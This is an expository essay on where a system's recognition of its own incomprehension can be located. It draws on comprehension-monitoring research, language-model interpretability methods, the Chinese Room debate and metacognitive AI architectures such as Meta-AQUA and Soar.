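# Can a system's self-check for understanding be located? The evidence on where incomprehension is recognised

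## What a self-check for understanding is and what it means to locate one

A self-check for understanding is a process inside a system whose output depends on whether the system has understood something and can change what the system does next. The system may be a person, a computer program, or an office that includes both. For example, a student reading an economics textbook doesn't follow a sentence about the money supply, so she rereads it and then asks for help. Some process in the student responds to the failure to understand and prompts these actions, without anyone else pointing out the problem. Psychologists use the term "comprehension monitoring" for the self-checking that people do while they read or listen. Baker, Zeliger-Kandasamy and DeWyngaert (2014), in *Neuroimaging Evidence of Comprehension Monitoring*, define it as the evaluation and regulation of comprehension, so it includes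 both noticing a difficulty and trying to repair it.

A teacher who hears the student read the sentence aloud with the stress in the wrong places might also conclude that the student has not understood it. This is an observer's judgement about the student's understanding, formed outside the student, and it could be correct even if the student had noticed nothing. It is a further question whether the student's own judgement draws on facts that the teacher has no access to (philosophers call this privileged access).

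### Failing, registering and reporting

When a student says "I don't follow" after hearing a sentence, three things have happened. The student tried to interpret the sentence and failed, a self-check registered the failure, and the student reported it. Here, "recognition of incomprehension" means the second step. Each step can happen without the one after it.

Readers often fail to understand a text without noticing. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave that name to the mistaken belief that one has understood. One of their texts reports frequent swings in which candidates the public prefers, and the next sentence offers an explanation of "this stability" in public opinion. They counted a reader as having the illusion only if the reader missed the contradiction and also rated their own comprehension 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. A reader who missed it but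 gave a lower rating may have registered that something was wrong without knowing what. A shorter example, which Baker and colleagues also discuss, is the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People who know that the ark was Noah's can answer "two" without noticing the error.

It is harder to detect when a reader registers a problem but doesn't report it. In *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, Winograd and Johnston (1980) had sixth-grade children read short stories that each contained a sentence that didn't belong. In one story about a day at the circus, the narrator's mother's best dish falls off the dinner table and breaks. If a child said nothing about the dish, the researchers could not tell whether the child had missed the problem or noticed it and kept quiet. They suggest that a child may keep quiet because they hesitate to criticise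 the experimenter, assume the writer made a slip, or expect a later sentence to clear it up.

A system or person can also report incomprehension without having registered any. A telephone menu may play "Sorry, I didn't understand that" after ten seconds of silence, and a member of an audience may say "I don't follow" as a polite form of disagreement. False alarms also occur, as when a reader doubts a sentence that they have read correctly. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) gives a reason to expect such errors, because it describes the feeling of having understood as, in many situations, an inference rather than a direct reading of how well the person's mind is working.

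What counts as a failure of understanding depends on the standard the reader applies. Baker and colleagues distinguish lexical standards (do I know this word?), syntactic ones (does the grammar hold together?) and semantic ones, which include whether a sentence fits the rest of the text and whether it fits what the reader knows about the world. The reader's purpose also matters. Winograd and Johnston point out that someone reading for the main idea may be satisfied with a passage in which one sentence contradicts the others. So there may be several self-checks to locate, such as one for unknown words and another for contradictions, and they may not be in the same place.

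### First-order and second-order processes

A first-order process does the task itself. In reading, that means recognising words, working out the grammar and connecting the sentence with what came before. A second-order process represents or evaluates a first-order process. The standard way of relating the two comes from the study of memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognition into an object-level and a meta-level, connected by monitoring and control. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, through which the meta-level modifies the object-level by starting, continuing or ending an action. Psychologists still use this scheme, and *Metacognition* (Koriat, 2015) uses it to introduce thinking about thinking.

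Their running example is a college student preparing for an exam. The student decides how well each item must be learned, studies it for a while, judges how well they have learned it, and compares that judgement with the target. If it falls short, the student keeps studying, perhaps by a different method; otherwise the student moves on. To do this, the meta-level needs some model of the object-level, however crude. The object-level has no model of the meta-level, and this asymmetry makes one of them "meta".

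Nelson and Narens also describe arrangements that lack part of the scheme. A mechanism may exert control without feedback, like a garden sprinkler on a timer. It may instead be "spylike", meaning that it has information about a system but no power over it, like a time traveller who is not allowed to affect history. Or two parts may inform and influence each other on equal terms, as two heads of department might, in which case neither is meta-level to the other. The spylike arrangement matters most for self-checks, because a process that tracks comprehension perfectly but can never alter what the system does is only monitoring, and so is not a self-check.

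First-order trouble in understanding a text is different from a second-order evaluation that detects the trouble. Reading slows down at a garbled sentence, but it would slow down even in a reader with no self-check, because finding an interpretation takes longer. Winograd and Johnston consider a mechanism in which the text clashes with the reader's expectations and a large enough mismatch produces a feeling of confusion. On that account, the mismatch itself could still be part of ordinary interpretation, and the second-order part would begin only where some process treats the mismatch as a sign that comprehension has failed. This line may be very hard to draw in a brain or a neural network.

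### Monitoring with and without consciousness

Functional self-monitoring requires only that an internal state depend on whether the monitored process has succeeded, and that later behaviour depend on that state. A file-transfer program can do this by computing a checksum (a short number derived from a document's contents), comparing it with the number the sender supplied, and requesting the document again if the two differ. Hardly anyone would think the program feels anything when it detects a mismatch.

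Conscious introspection is a stronger notion than functional monitoring. The student in the opening example presumably felt lost and could attend to that feeling. Functional monitoring in people often comes with such experiences, but researchers can test for it without deciding whether any experience is present. They can vary whether comprehension succeeds and see whether the internal state changes accordingly, then alter the internal state and see whether behaviour changes. A positive result would establish that an animal, a person or a machine has a working self-check, but would leave open whether it is aware of anything.

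Introspective reports remain useful under this approach, which Nelson and Narens explain by comparing introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer assumed that the view through the telescope was accurate, whereas a specialist in optics examines the telescope itself to learn what it shows correctly and where it distorts. Nelson and Narens likewise treat people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own processes, and treat what people say about themselves as data that a theory has to explain. They add that a distorted introspection can still have effects, because a system may use it to change its own behaviour, as when a student closes a book after wrongly judging a chapter to be clear.

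### Four meanings of "where"

Asking where a self-check happens can mean asking which of several nested systems contains it, which physical part carries it out, at which stage of processing it occurs, or which functional role it plays. The first question arises in Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering questions in a language he cannot read.

The four questions can have different answers even in a simple case. Suppose a translation office uses a program to translate German into English. The program splits each sentence into words, looks each one up in its dictionary and arranges the English words in order. When a lookup fails, it copies the German word across unchanged and adds it to a log. An editor reads the log the next morning and pulls the translations that look worst.

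Which system recognises the incomprehension depends largely on where one draws the boundary. The editor is outside the program, so her verdict on it is an observer's judgement, but she is part of the office, so her reading of the log is part of the office's self-check. The editor and the log are the same under both descriptions. Physically, the failed lookup happens in a processor and some memory on a server, perhaps in another city. Moving the program to a new machine changes that physical location but none of the other answers about where the check is. The two checks also happen at different stages, since the lookup fails before the program has assembled a sentence, while the editor gives her verdict hours after the translation is complete.

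The log entry's functional role is a separate matter from its server and stage. The entry carries information but has no effect on what the program does afterwards, which is controlled by the editor. If one extra line of code made the program halt and ask for help when a lookup failed, the same event, on the same server and at the same stage, would become part of a complete self-check in the program.

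The example also shows how narrow a check can be. Germans say *Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof* (literally "I understand only railway station") when they understand nothing. Every word is in the dictionary, so the program prints the nonsensical literal translation and logs nothing. A cruder program might log every word of more than fifteen letters. It would catch some of the same words, since dictionaries omit many long German compounds, but length is a surface cue that predicts incomprehension from the input alone, without using the system's internal state. A failed lookup depends on what the program's dictionary contains, so the same word could give a different result with a different dictionary.

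### Looking inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and altering such models, describes the decoder-only transformer as the predominant design. A model of this kind first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that lets non-experts experiment on a model's internals. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises step by step.

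Every layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. If *x<sub>l</sub>* is the residual stream as it enters layer *l*, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_l + \text{attention}_l(x_l)$$

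$$x_{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}_l(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

"Stage of processing" therefore has two coordinates in a transformer, the layer and the position. Attention cannot draw on later positions, so an unintelligible word in the middle of a question can leave traces at that word and after it, but not before. Lincroft and colleagues explain that each run of the model has only its trained weights and the text so far to work with. If a model writes "this term is unclear", that sentence becomes input for everything it writes next, so part of a self-check might run through the model's own output.

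Researchers can read a model's activations or change them. Lincroft and colleagues say that observing a state shows what the model represents, while intervening on it shows what the model uses. A probe is a tool for reading activations. To build one, a researcher might record the activations at one layer while a model answers a thousand questions, mark which answers were wrong, and train a simple classifier to predict the errors from the activations. The most common kind of classifier computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. If it succeeds on new questions, the activations carry information about the errors, but that information may only be a surface cue, such as the presence of rare words. The probe's output is also an outside observer's judgement, made with unusually good access, and the model itself may not use the information the probe detects.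 For this reason *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which proposes a procedure for analysing features in language models, treats probing and causal validation as separate stages.

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, the researcher gives the model the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. *MURANO* (2026), which describes software for such experiments, also covers path patching, which limits the swap to the information passing from one chosen component to another. To study incomprehension, a researcher could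 use a clear request and a garbled one as the two source prompts, and measure whether the model asks for clarification. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to computer code, warns that the results depend on the choice of prompts and outcome, and on how large a piece of the model the researcher swaps.

Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with the component's average over many inputs. Since the residual stream is a sum, this means removing one term or holding it constant. If a model stops flagging garbled questions after an ablation, the component was necessary for the flagging in some way, but its role may have been first-order, such as parsing the questions, which the check depends on. A researcher therefore needs to measure performance on the task as well as the flagging.

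Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, replacing *x* with *x* + α*v*. The vector *v* might be the average difference between activations on garbled and on clear questions, and the number α sets the strength and direction of the push. *CBMAS* (2026), a framework for studying behaviour through steering, systematically varies both α and the depth of the layer where the vector is added. If a larger α makes the model say "I don't understand" more often, the vector has some control over what the model says. It might strengthen the registration of a failure to understand, or it might act only on the later report, making those words more likely whatever the model has understood.

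## The thought experiment: who notices the incomprehension in Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle proposed the Chinese Room thought experiment in 1980 to argue against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands language. Most of the debate has been about whether the room understands Chinese. But the argument also contains a self-check, because the man who follows the rules considers whether he understands the Chinese and finds that he doesn't. This raises the question of where that check happens and which system it checks.

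### The argument and the man's verdict

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, uses as his example programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a customer is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated in the story. Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand, locked in a room. He has one batch of Chinese writing, then gets a second with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by shape. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to send back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script (background information about restaurants), a story and some questions, or that they call what he sends back answers. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native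 speaker's.

The same people also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside the room, his English and Chinese answers look equally good.

Searle then writes that it seems to him "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories. He concludes that Schank's computer doesn't understand any stories either, because it has nothing that he lacks. So he finds out something about himself and then extends it to every machine that runs the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets the reasoning out roughly as follows:

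1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The man's introspection is the evidence for the second premise. His behaviour couldn't support it, since by stipulation he behaves just like someone who understands. Searle relies on introspection deliberately, because he thinks a good way to test a theory of mind is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory says. In Scientific American (1990) he described the refutation as one any person can try. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes his maxim "always insist on the first-person point of view", and reports that Daniel Dennett and others saw in it a leaning towards dualism, the view that the mind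 is something over and above the physical.

The man's self-check seems to work well. He recognises that he understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones, and this could change what he does next (he might ask for a translation). A few critics think he would eventually pick up some Chinese, but most accept his verdict about himself and disagree with Searle about what else it is evidence of.

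### Can the man testify for the program?

*Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (Harnad, 2001) makes the best case for treating the man's verdict as evidence about the program. Normally nobody can check directly whether another entity has mental states, because they would have to be that entity. Harnad argues that computationalism allows one exception. Computationalism is the theory that mental states are computational states, and that a computational state is the same whatever hardware implements it. If that is right, a person who runs the program is in the same computational state as the computer and can check for understanding himself. If he finds none, no machine understands just by running that program. Harnad calls this exception "Searle's Periscope".

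Harnad acknowledges that the argument works only if understanding is a conscious state, one whose presence or absence a person can truthfully report. He allows for unconscious understanding only in beings that are otherwise conscious, and only briefly, as when someone's fingers dial a phone number the person can't recall. He also points out that the periscope would fail for a machine that worked partly by something other than computation, because Searle could not then be the entire system.

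However, even if the man is the entire system, his introspection may not cover all of it. He might carry out every step of a process while the part of him that judges his own understanding has no access to what the steps together amount to. The main replies to Searle depend on this gap between what he does and what he can introspect.

### The systems reply and the memorised rulebook

Supporters of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only part of a system that does. That system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. *Block's Reply*, a Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi page contrasting passages from Searle and the philosopher Ned Block, quotes Block dividing the reply into a negative claim and a positive one. The negative claim is that what is true of a part may be false of the whole. For example, Bill's company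 may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. The positive claim is that the man, the program and the paper together understand Chinese.

If the negative claim is right, the man's self-check is accurate but applies only to him. The positive claim needs its own evidence. Searle complains that the only evidence offered for it is the room's right answers, and he meant his example to show that right answers aren't enough. Neither side has yet consulted a self-check that belongs to the whole system.

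Searle replies by having the man memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Now "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", so if he doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either. But the man's verdict counts as the system's verdict on itself only if a person's self-check reaches everything that goes on inside the person, and in general it doesn't. The philosopher Jack Copeland, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball. Most people who can catch would sincerely say that they have no idea how to solve a tensor equation.

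Block makes a similar point by imagining the memorised program as an office job. From nine to five, the man responds to everything according to the program. If someone speaks to him in English, he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese, or he produces a badly pronounced "No speak English", which he may not even recognise as English. At five o'clock he stops, and Chinese is just noise to him again. The same body would give opposite answers about whether it understands Chinese, depending on the time of day. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi also quotes Block's diagnosis that Searle infers that the Chinese system has no thoughts from the fact that the man is unaware of any. Block says this inference is invalid because in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others.

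Searle anticipated the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems. He replies that they are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. His next sentence begins "All he knows" and describes symbols coming in at one end, rules written in English, and other symbols going out. This describes well what the man knows about his job. Searle may be right that there is nothing more to the Chinese subsystem, but here he is describing it from the English subsystem's point of view, so his description isn't independent evidence for that claim.

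Searle also has an argument against the systems reply that doesn't rely on the man's introspection. His stomach processes information too, at some level of description, and he thinks supporters of the reply have no principled way to deny that it understands. To answer him, they would have to say which systems are candidates for understanding at all, and pointing out the limits of introspection doesn't do that.

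### The virtual mind reply

According to the virtual mind reply, running the program may create a new agent distinct from both the man and the whole system. Similarly, a games console can run two characters, one who speaks only Chinese and one who speaks only English, without being either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher David Cole argued for this by imagining what people outside the room might ask in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give the man's height or his breakfast, and his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. Cole also imagined people sending in questions in English, in which case the answers would seem to reveal two individuals with different histories. In another of his cases, one program answers in both Chinese and Korean, and each respondent denies knowing the other's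 language.

The reply therefore offers a second candidate for who performs the self-check. If there is a Chinese-speaking agent, that agent should be asked whether it understands, and the man's report is about someone else.

Critics suspect that this just dismisses inconvenient testimony. Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) debated the point in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, where the computer scientist Donald Perlis said that higher levels of organisation are, by definition, not visible from lower ones. Someone could follow rules about pixels and motor commands that produce brilliant chess without knowing there was a game. Similarly, Searle has put himself at a level where he would find no understanding of Chinese even if computationalism were true. Perlis concluded that the thought experiment can't count against computationalism, because its result is exactly what the theory predicts.

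Harnad replied that Perlis was looking for grounds to discount the only witness who could contradict him. The program's output has to make sense as a Chinese speaker's conversation, so the virtual agent will never deny that it understands. Patrick Hayes, another computer scientist, proposed a test in which someone waiting for a reply to a Chinese question quickly asks "How's it going?" in English. If the man snaps that he is trying to keep track of the rules, Hayes would say that the program isn't really running and that a person is only simulating it. Block disagreed, saying that such an answer would show a faulty implementation, which is still an implementation. Harnad thought the test mattered only for whether the system could still contradict what people projected onto it.

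I'm convinced by Perlis's point that the man would say "I don't understand Chinese" whether or not some higher-level system understood it, so his denial isn't evidence either way. But Harnad is also right that discounting the denial doesn't support the claim that such a system understands Chinese.

### The same question through two slots

The blogger Zinbiel, in *Searle's Inside Man*, asks where incomprehension is recognised, physically and functionally. To find out, Zinbiel gives the room two input slots, one for Chinese and one for English, each with its own output slot. Chinese cards go through the rulebook, and English cards go straight to the man. Searle's original room also handled both languages, but its English questions were only about the English stories, whereas Zinbiel uses the English slot to ask about the Chinese conversation.

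Suppose the room has just discussed a Chinese story about burgers, and someone posts a card in English that reads, "Do you know what we've been discussing?" The man thinks back over his work and remembers shapes and rules but no topic. He writes that he wasn't aware of any discussion, though he had suspected this was some sort of language program, perhaps a Chinese one. He works out this answer entirely in his head. The rulebook matters only because he remembers using it, and he doesn't need to open it.

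Then someone posts the same question in Chinese. The man can't tell that it is a question. He looks up the shapes, applies the rules to whatever notes the program keeps about the story, and copies out characters that mean "Of course I know." His eyes, hands and short-term memory take part in every step, but what he believes about the task, including whether he understands it, has no effect on which characters he writes.

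The man helps to cause both answers, since without him neither card would get a reply. But his memories and knowledge of languages determine the content of the English answer, while the rules and notes determine that of the Chinese one. An experimenter could confirm this by altering one source and leaving the other alone. If the man memorised the rulebook, both answers would come from the same brain, perhaps from overlapping tissue. Physical location would then no longer separate the two sources, but their functional roles still would.

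Searle's negative verdict comes from the man's own self-check. It is a genuine recognition of the man's own incomprehension, but it is an observer's judgement about the room, even though he sits inside it and carries out all its operations. Since the man is fictional, Searle's readers make the judgement by imagining being him and consulting their own brains. Zinbiel asks whether any reader has ever used a paper algorithm to decide what to think of the argument.

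### The man as a false proxy

Zinbiel objects that Searle uses one cognitive system, the man, as a proxy for another, the room, when the man is badly placed to judge it. Leibniz set a precedent in 1714 when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. That visitor is clearly an outsider, whereas Searle's man looks much more like an insider because he carries out every step of the program.

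Carrying out every step may give the man a worse view of what the room understands. The work takes up his attention and is so slow that he forgets the start of a pattern long before he reaches its end. Zinbiel compares him to someone who labels the parts of speech in every sentence of a novel, and who will probably follow the plot less well than someone who just reads it. In a more extreme version, the man has brain damage and remembers only the last rule he followed. The room's conversation would be as good as before, but nobody would trust this man's opinion of what it understood. Zinbiel thinks an ordinary man has the same problem to a lesser degree, because he can't hold billions of numbers in his head and see how they relate.

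The man would also report that he understood no Chinese whichever program he followed, whether it was one of Schank's restaurant scripts, a paper version of a modern language model, or a program far more intelligent than any human. Zinbiel takes this as a sign that the argument proves too much. Searle wouldn't be troubled by it, since he meant his conclusion to cover every possible program. But because the man's report never changes, it can't show whether one program understands more than another.

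Zinbiel has a related complaint, that the systems reply changes what people are judging without changing who does the judging. A reader who agrees with Searle can agree to judge the whole system and still imagine himself in the man's place, looking around at the paper and finding no understanding. If a machine took over the man's job and followed the same rules, the system would understand as much or as little Chinese as before, but no one inside would be left to say that it understood nothing. Zinbiel thinks the virtual mind reply comes closer to the real flaw because it separates the Chinese-speaking system from the man, although the word "mind" assumes too much, since something unconscious might also understand.

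This is a fair criticism of the systems reply as Searle stated it, but others had already made a large part of this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Boden observed in 1988 that the scenario asks us to take the perspective of the implementer, who naturally fails to see the larger picture. Perlis's objection was also about the level from which the man testifies. The two-slot version adds a way to check, by putting the same question to both systems and tracing each answer to the information that determined it.

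### What the room's "of course" is worth

Searle could accept all of this tracing and still deny that the room understands Chinese. "Of course I know" is one more string of symbols that the rules produce. A program that passes for a native speaker has to say yes when asked whether it has followed a simple story, because a native speaker would. So the room would say yes, and the man would say no, whether or not the room understood. Even a person's sincere "yes" can be wrong, as it was for the readers with an illusion of knowing in Glenberg and his colleagues' experiment.

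The Chinese answer may not come from a self-check at all. One rulebook might have the man reply "Of course" to any question of the form "Do you know what we've been discussing?" Another might have him search the notes for a completed interpretation of the story, reply "Of course" only if he finds one, and otherwise send out a request to repeat the story. Only the second rulebook contains a functional self-check, but Searle's description fits both, and both produce the same answer when the story is clear. To tell whether there is a self-check, one would have to read the rules as well as trace the answer to the rulebook.

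Even the second rulebook wouldn't persuade Searle. He thinks the computer lacks something more basic than "second-order information about the interpretation of its first-order symbols", because the first-order symbols have no interpretation at all as far as the computer is concerned. A second-order process would only add more symbols. On this view, a rule for detecting a completed interpretation would just check whether some marks on paper stood in the right relation to others. The rule could be useful and reliable, and could prompt requests for help at the right moments, without the room understanding anything in Searle's sense.

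Searle's wider argument doesn't depend entirely on the man either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its main premises: programs are purely formal, minds have meaningful contents, and form alone is not enough for meaning. The room is usually taken to support the last premise. If the man is a false proxy for the system, the premise loses that support but could still be true. Searle also describes a version in which the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes that copies the neurons of a Chinese speaker. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the claim about the pipes can't rest on the man's introspection, and seems to rest on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things, the same intuition behind Leibniz's mill.

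The pipes create a difficulty for Searle, though. If they copy the whole pattern of activity in a Chinese speaker's brain, they also copy the activity behind the speaker's reports of understanding. They would then produce the same reports, which on Searle's view would be false. Zinbiel argues that if real understanding makes no difference to how neurons fire, Searle couldn't detect it in himself either. Searle could answer that understanding helps cause the report in a living brain, while the pipes produce the same report by another route, just as either smoke or a faulty timer might set off a fire alarm. He would then need to explain how the man's self-check responds to understanding itself, and not just to the pattern of activity that the brain and the pipes share.

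## Programs and models built with an explicit monitor

Finding out whether the Chinese Room contained a self-check would have required reading its rulebook. A computer program can be read in this way, and some researchers have written programs with a part designed to register failures in the rest. The designers of such a program decided where the check happens, so its location doesn't have to be inferred.

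### A story about a ball

Meta-AQUA is a program from the 1990s that tries to explain why characters in short stories act as they do. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, used it to study how a program could decide what to learn from its own mistakes. Another program generates the stories and supplies them as ready-made concepts instead of English text, so Meta-AQUA never has to process an unknown word or a tangled sentence (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011, *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*). It counts a story as understood if its representation of the story predicts later events, is coherent, and gives motives for odd events.

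Cox and Ram illustrate the method with a story about Elvis, who is bored and asks Lynn to play ball. Lynn fetches a baseball from the garage and hits it hard so that it will reach Elvis in left field. Suppose the program knows only one reason for hitting things, which is to cause pain. It would then go through these steps:

1. The program's knowledge implies that people hit living things. A ball isn't alive, so the event is an anomaly and raises the question of why Lynn hit it.
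2. The program retrieves its only explanation for hitting and predicts that Lynn wanted to hurt the ball.
3. The story gives a different reason, that Lynn wanted the ball to reach Elvis. The program compares this with its prediction and finds a mismatch, which it registers as a failure of its reasoning.
4. The program examines a trace, a stored record of the reasoning that came before the failure. The trace contains the wrong guess, the grounds for it and the explanation that turned out to be right. The program matches the trace against a library of known kinds of failure and finds the fault: it had no other explanation to choose from.
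5. It sets itself learning goals. One is to store the new explanation, that people hit things to move them. Another is to learn when each explanation applies.
6. A planner chooses learning algorithms and puts them in order. Running them changes the program's background knowledge, so that a similar story shouldn't cause the same failure.

The program recognises its incomprehension at step 3, when it compares two explanations of what Lynn did and finds a mismatch. It examines the trace of its own reasoning only afterwards, to find the cause, though this seems the most introspective part of the process. The comparison belongs to a self-check, and not just to ordinary interpretation, because the program treats the mismatch as a fault in its own reasoning and sends the trace to a separate learning subsystem.

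This check relies on the story to supply the right answer. If the story had ended as soon as Lynn hit the ball, nothing would have contradicted the guess. The program would have kept its wrong explanation, much like the readers with an illusion of knowing in Glenberg and his colleagues' experiment.

Cox and Ram tested Meta-AQUA against a version without learning goals, and the full program did significantly better. They also found that running the learning algorithms in an arbitrary order could be worse than not learning at all. For example, if one algorithm deletes every memory at or below some level of confidence before another raises the confidence of useful memories, it destroys memories that the second would have saved. These results support step 5, setting learning goals. They don't measure how much the check at step 3 contributes, because the experiment left that check in place.

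### Anomalies and impasses

The Meta-Cognitive Loop is a more general design. Anderson and Perlis proposed it in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* as a remedy for brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail completely when conditions differ slightly from those they were designed for. One of their examples is a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't detect. A check on whether the vehicle was moving forward would have been the first step towards a solution.

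The loop notes an anomaly, assesses it, and guides a response. In the version Cox and colleagues describe, the loop is a module attached to a "host" system such as a robot. The host sends the module the expected result of each action, for instance that the robot should be at X within ten seconds of the command "go to location X". If the robot isn't there in time, the module notes an anomaly. It then estimates the probability of various underlying failures and chooses the response with the highest expected net benefit. The robot might try again, recalibrate its sensors, ask for help or give up.

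Meta-AQUA needs a detailed explanation of what went wrong before it can repair anything, but the Meta-Cognitive Loop can work with much less. Anderson and Perlis argue that a system that can't identify a problem can still improve its performance by noticing that something is wrong and asking for help, as students lost in a textbook often do.

Anderson and Perlis base the loop on active logic, a formal system in which every inference takes one step of time. This lets a program draw conclusions about what it believed a moment ago. If it holds both a statement *P* and its negation at step *i*, a rule adds a new statement at the next step:

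$$\text{step } i:\ P,\ \neg P \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \text{step } i+1:\ \text{Contra}(i, P, \neg P)$$

The new statement is second-order because it is about the program's own beliefs. But the program keeps it in the same store as those beliefs, and the same reasoning process that works with *P* also detects the contradiction and deals with it. So a self-check doesn't require a separate module. The program can also find out that it doesn't know something, such as the meaning of a word, by searching its store and finding no entry.

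The contradiction rule catches only direct contradictions. If two beliefs conflict through consequences the program hasn't worked out yet, it won't detect the conflict until it derives both a statement and its negation. Anderson and Perlis point out that no program with a sufficiently expressive language can avoid this, because there is no general procedure for deciding whether a set of beliefs is consistent.

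Soar, a cognitive architecture (software that models the general workings of a mind) dating from the early 1980s, uses another kind of trigger. It runs by repeatedly choosing an "operator", the next step to take. Its rules propose operators and state preferences among them. When no rule proposes an operator, or two are equally good, Soar declares an impasse and sets up a subgoal to find the knowledge that would settle the choice. It works on the subgoal with the same machinery and returns to the original task once it has an answer.

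An impasse doesn't require a failed prediction, so Soar can detect a gap in its knowledge before it has made a mistake. However, Soar reaches no impasse when its knowledge is decisive but wrong. If the only explanation for hitting in a Soar program were that people hit things to hurt them, the program could apply it to Lynn's behaviour without an impasse. It would need a further check, such as Meta-AQUA's comparison with the rest of the story, to find the error.

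### How common these designs are, and how well tested

Only about a third of cognitive architectures include any metacognition, according to a 2020 review by Kotseruba and Tsotsos. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) searched 16 databases for architectures that keep a record over time of their own processing and use it to improve their performance. They screened more than 5,000 records and found 36 in work published up to 2023. Just over half have a separate meta-level that monitors and controls the object-level. Nearly a fifth use the same mechanisms for both levels, often because their designers worry that if thinking about thought needs its own module, checking that module would need another, and so on.

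The evidence that these records help is limited. Researchers had run a quantitative test with and without the feature for only about 17% of the architectures. Five of the six tested did consistently better with it. In one case, a tutoring program recommended a usable resource 98% of the time with its memory tracing on and 71% with it off. The sixth, a version of the architecture ACT-R, generally did worse on a problem-solving task with the feature on, except when the problems were randomised or made smaller. Nobody had compared two of the architectures with each other. The test tasks were very simple, such as looking after plants on a ten-by-ten board or operating a light switch.

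Nolte and colleagues explain why a with-and-without test is sometimes uninformative. SCADS, a program that imitates how young children discover ways to add numbers, learns by analysing traces of its earlier attempts. Without the traces it would probably not learn at all, so the test would compare a program that learns with one that doesn't.

### What earns the label "monitor"

Whether a module is a self-check depends on what it responds to and what it changes, whatever its designers call it. Meta-AQUA's traces, for example, contain entries with names such as "Infer" and "Pose Question", but the program would behave in exactly the same way if someone consistently replaced these names with numbers.

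The functional label fits Meta-AQUA within its narrow domain. If the program already knew that people hit balls to move them, the sentence about Lynn would produce no mismatch. The mismatch signal therefore depends on the program's knowledge as well as on the story, and it leads to learning. Searle's objection to the story programs from Schank's group, whose ideas Meta-AQUA borrows, would also apply to Meta-AQUA, but it doesn't affect the functional label.

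Cox and colleagues, who include one of the designers of the Meta-Cognitive Loop, say that two versions of it were not strictly metacognitive, because they monitored behaviour and not beliefs. For example, a robot that arrives late at a location has failed at its task, but it may have interpreted the command correctly. They add that neither the loop nor Meta-AQUA has an explicit model of itself. Neither program could identify what kinds of task it is good at, or detect while working on a problem whether it was getting close to an answer.

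These programs prove that a self-check can be a distinct step in a known place, but they are not evidence that brains or trained neural networks work the same way. Nobody designed a monitor into the brain, and a network might learn to ask for help at the right moments without having a part that does only the checking. Psychologists face the same problem when they put a monitor into a model of a person, and they have debated it most thoroughly for speech.

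### How speakers catch their own slips

People often correct a slip of the tongue almost as soon as they make it. The speaker knows what they meant, so the slip isn't a failure of understanding, but correcting it raises the same question of whether a separate process does the checking. Both sides of the debate accept that speakers catch some errors by listening to themselves and others without hearing them. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, notes that people sometimes stop only 100 to 150 milliseconds after an error, which is too soon to have heard it. The dispute is about how this internal monitoring works.

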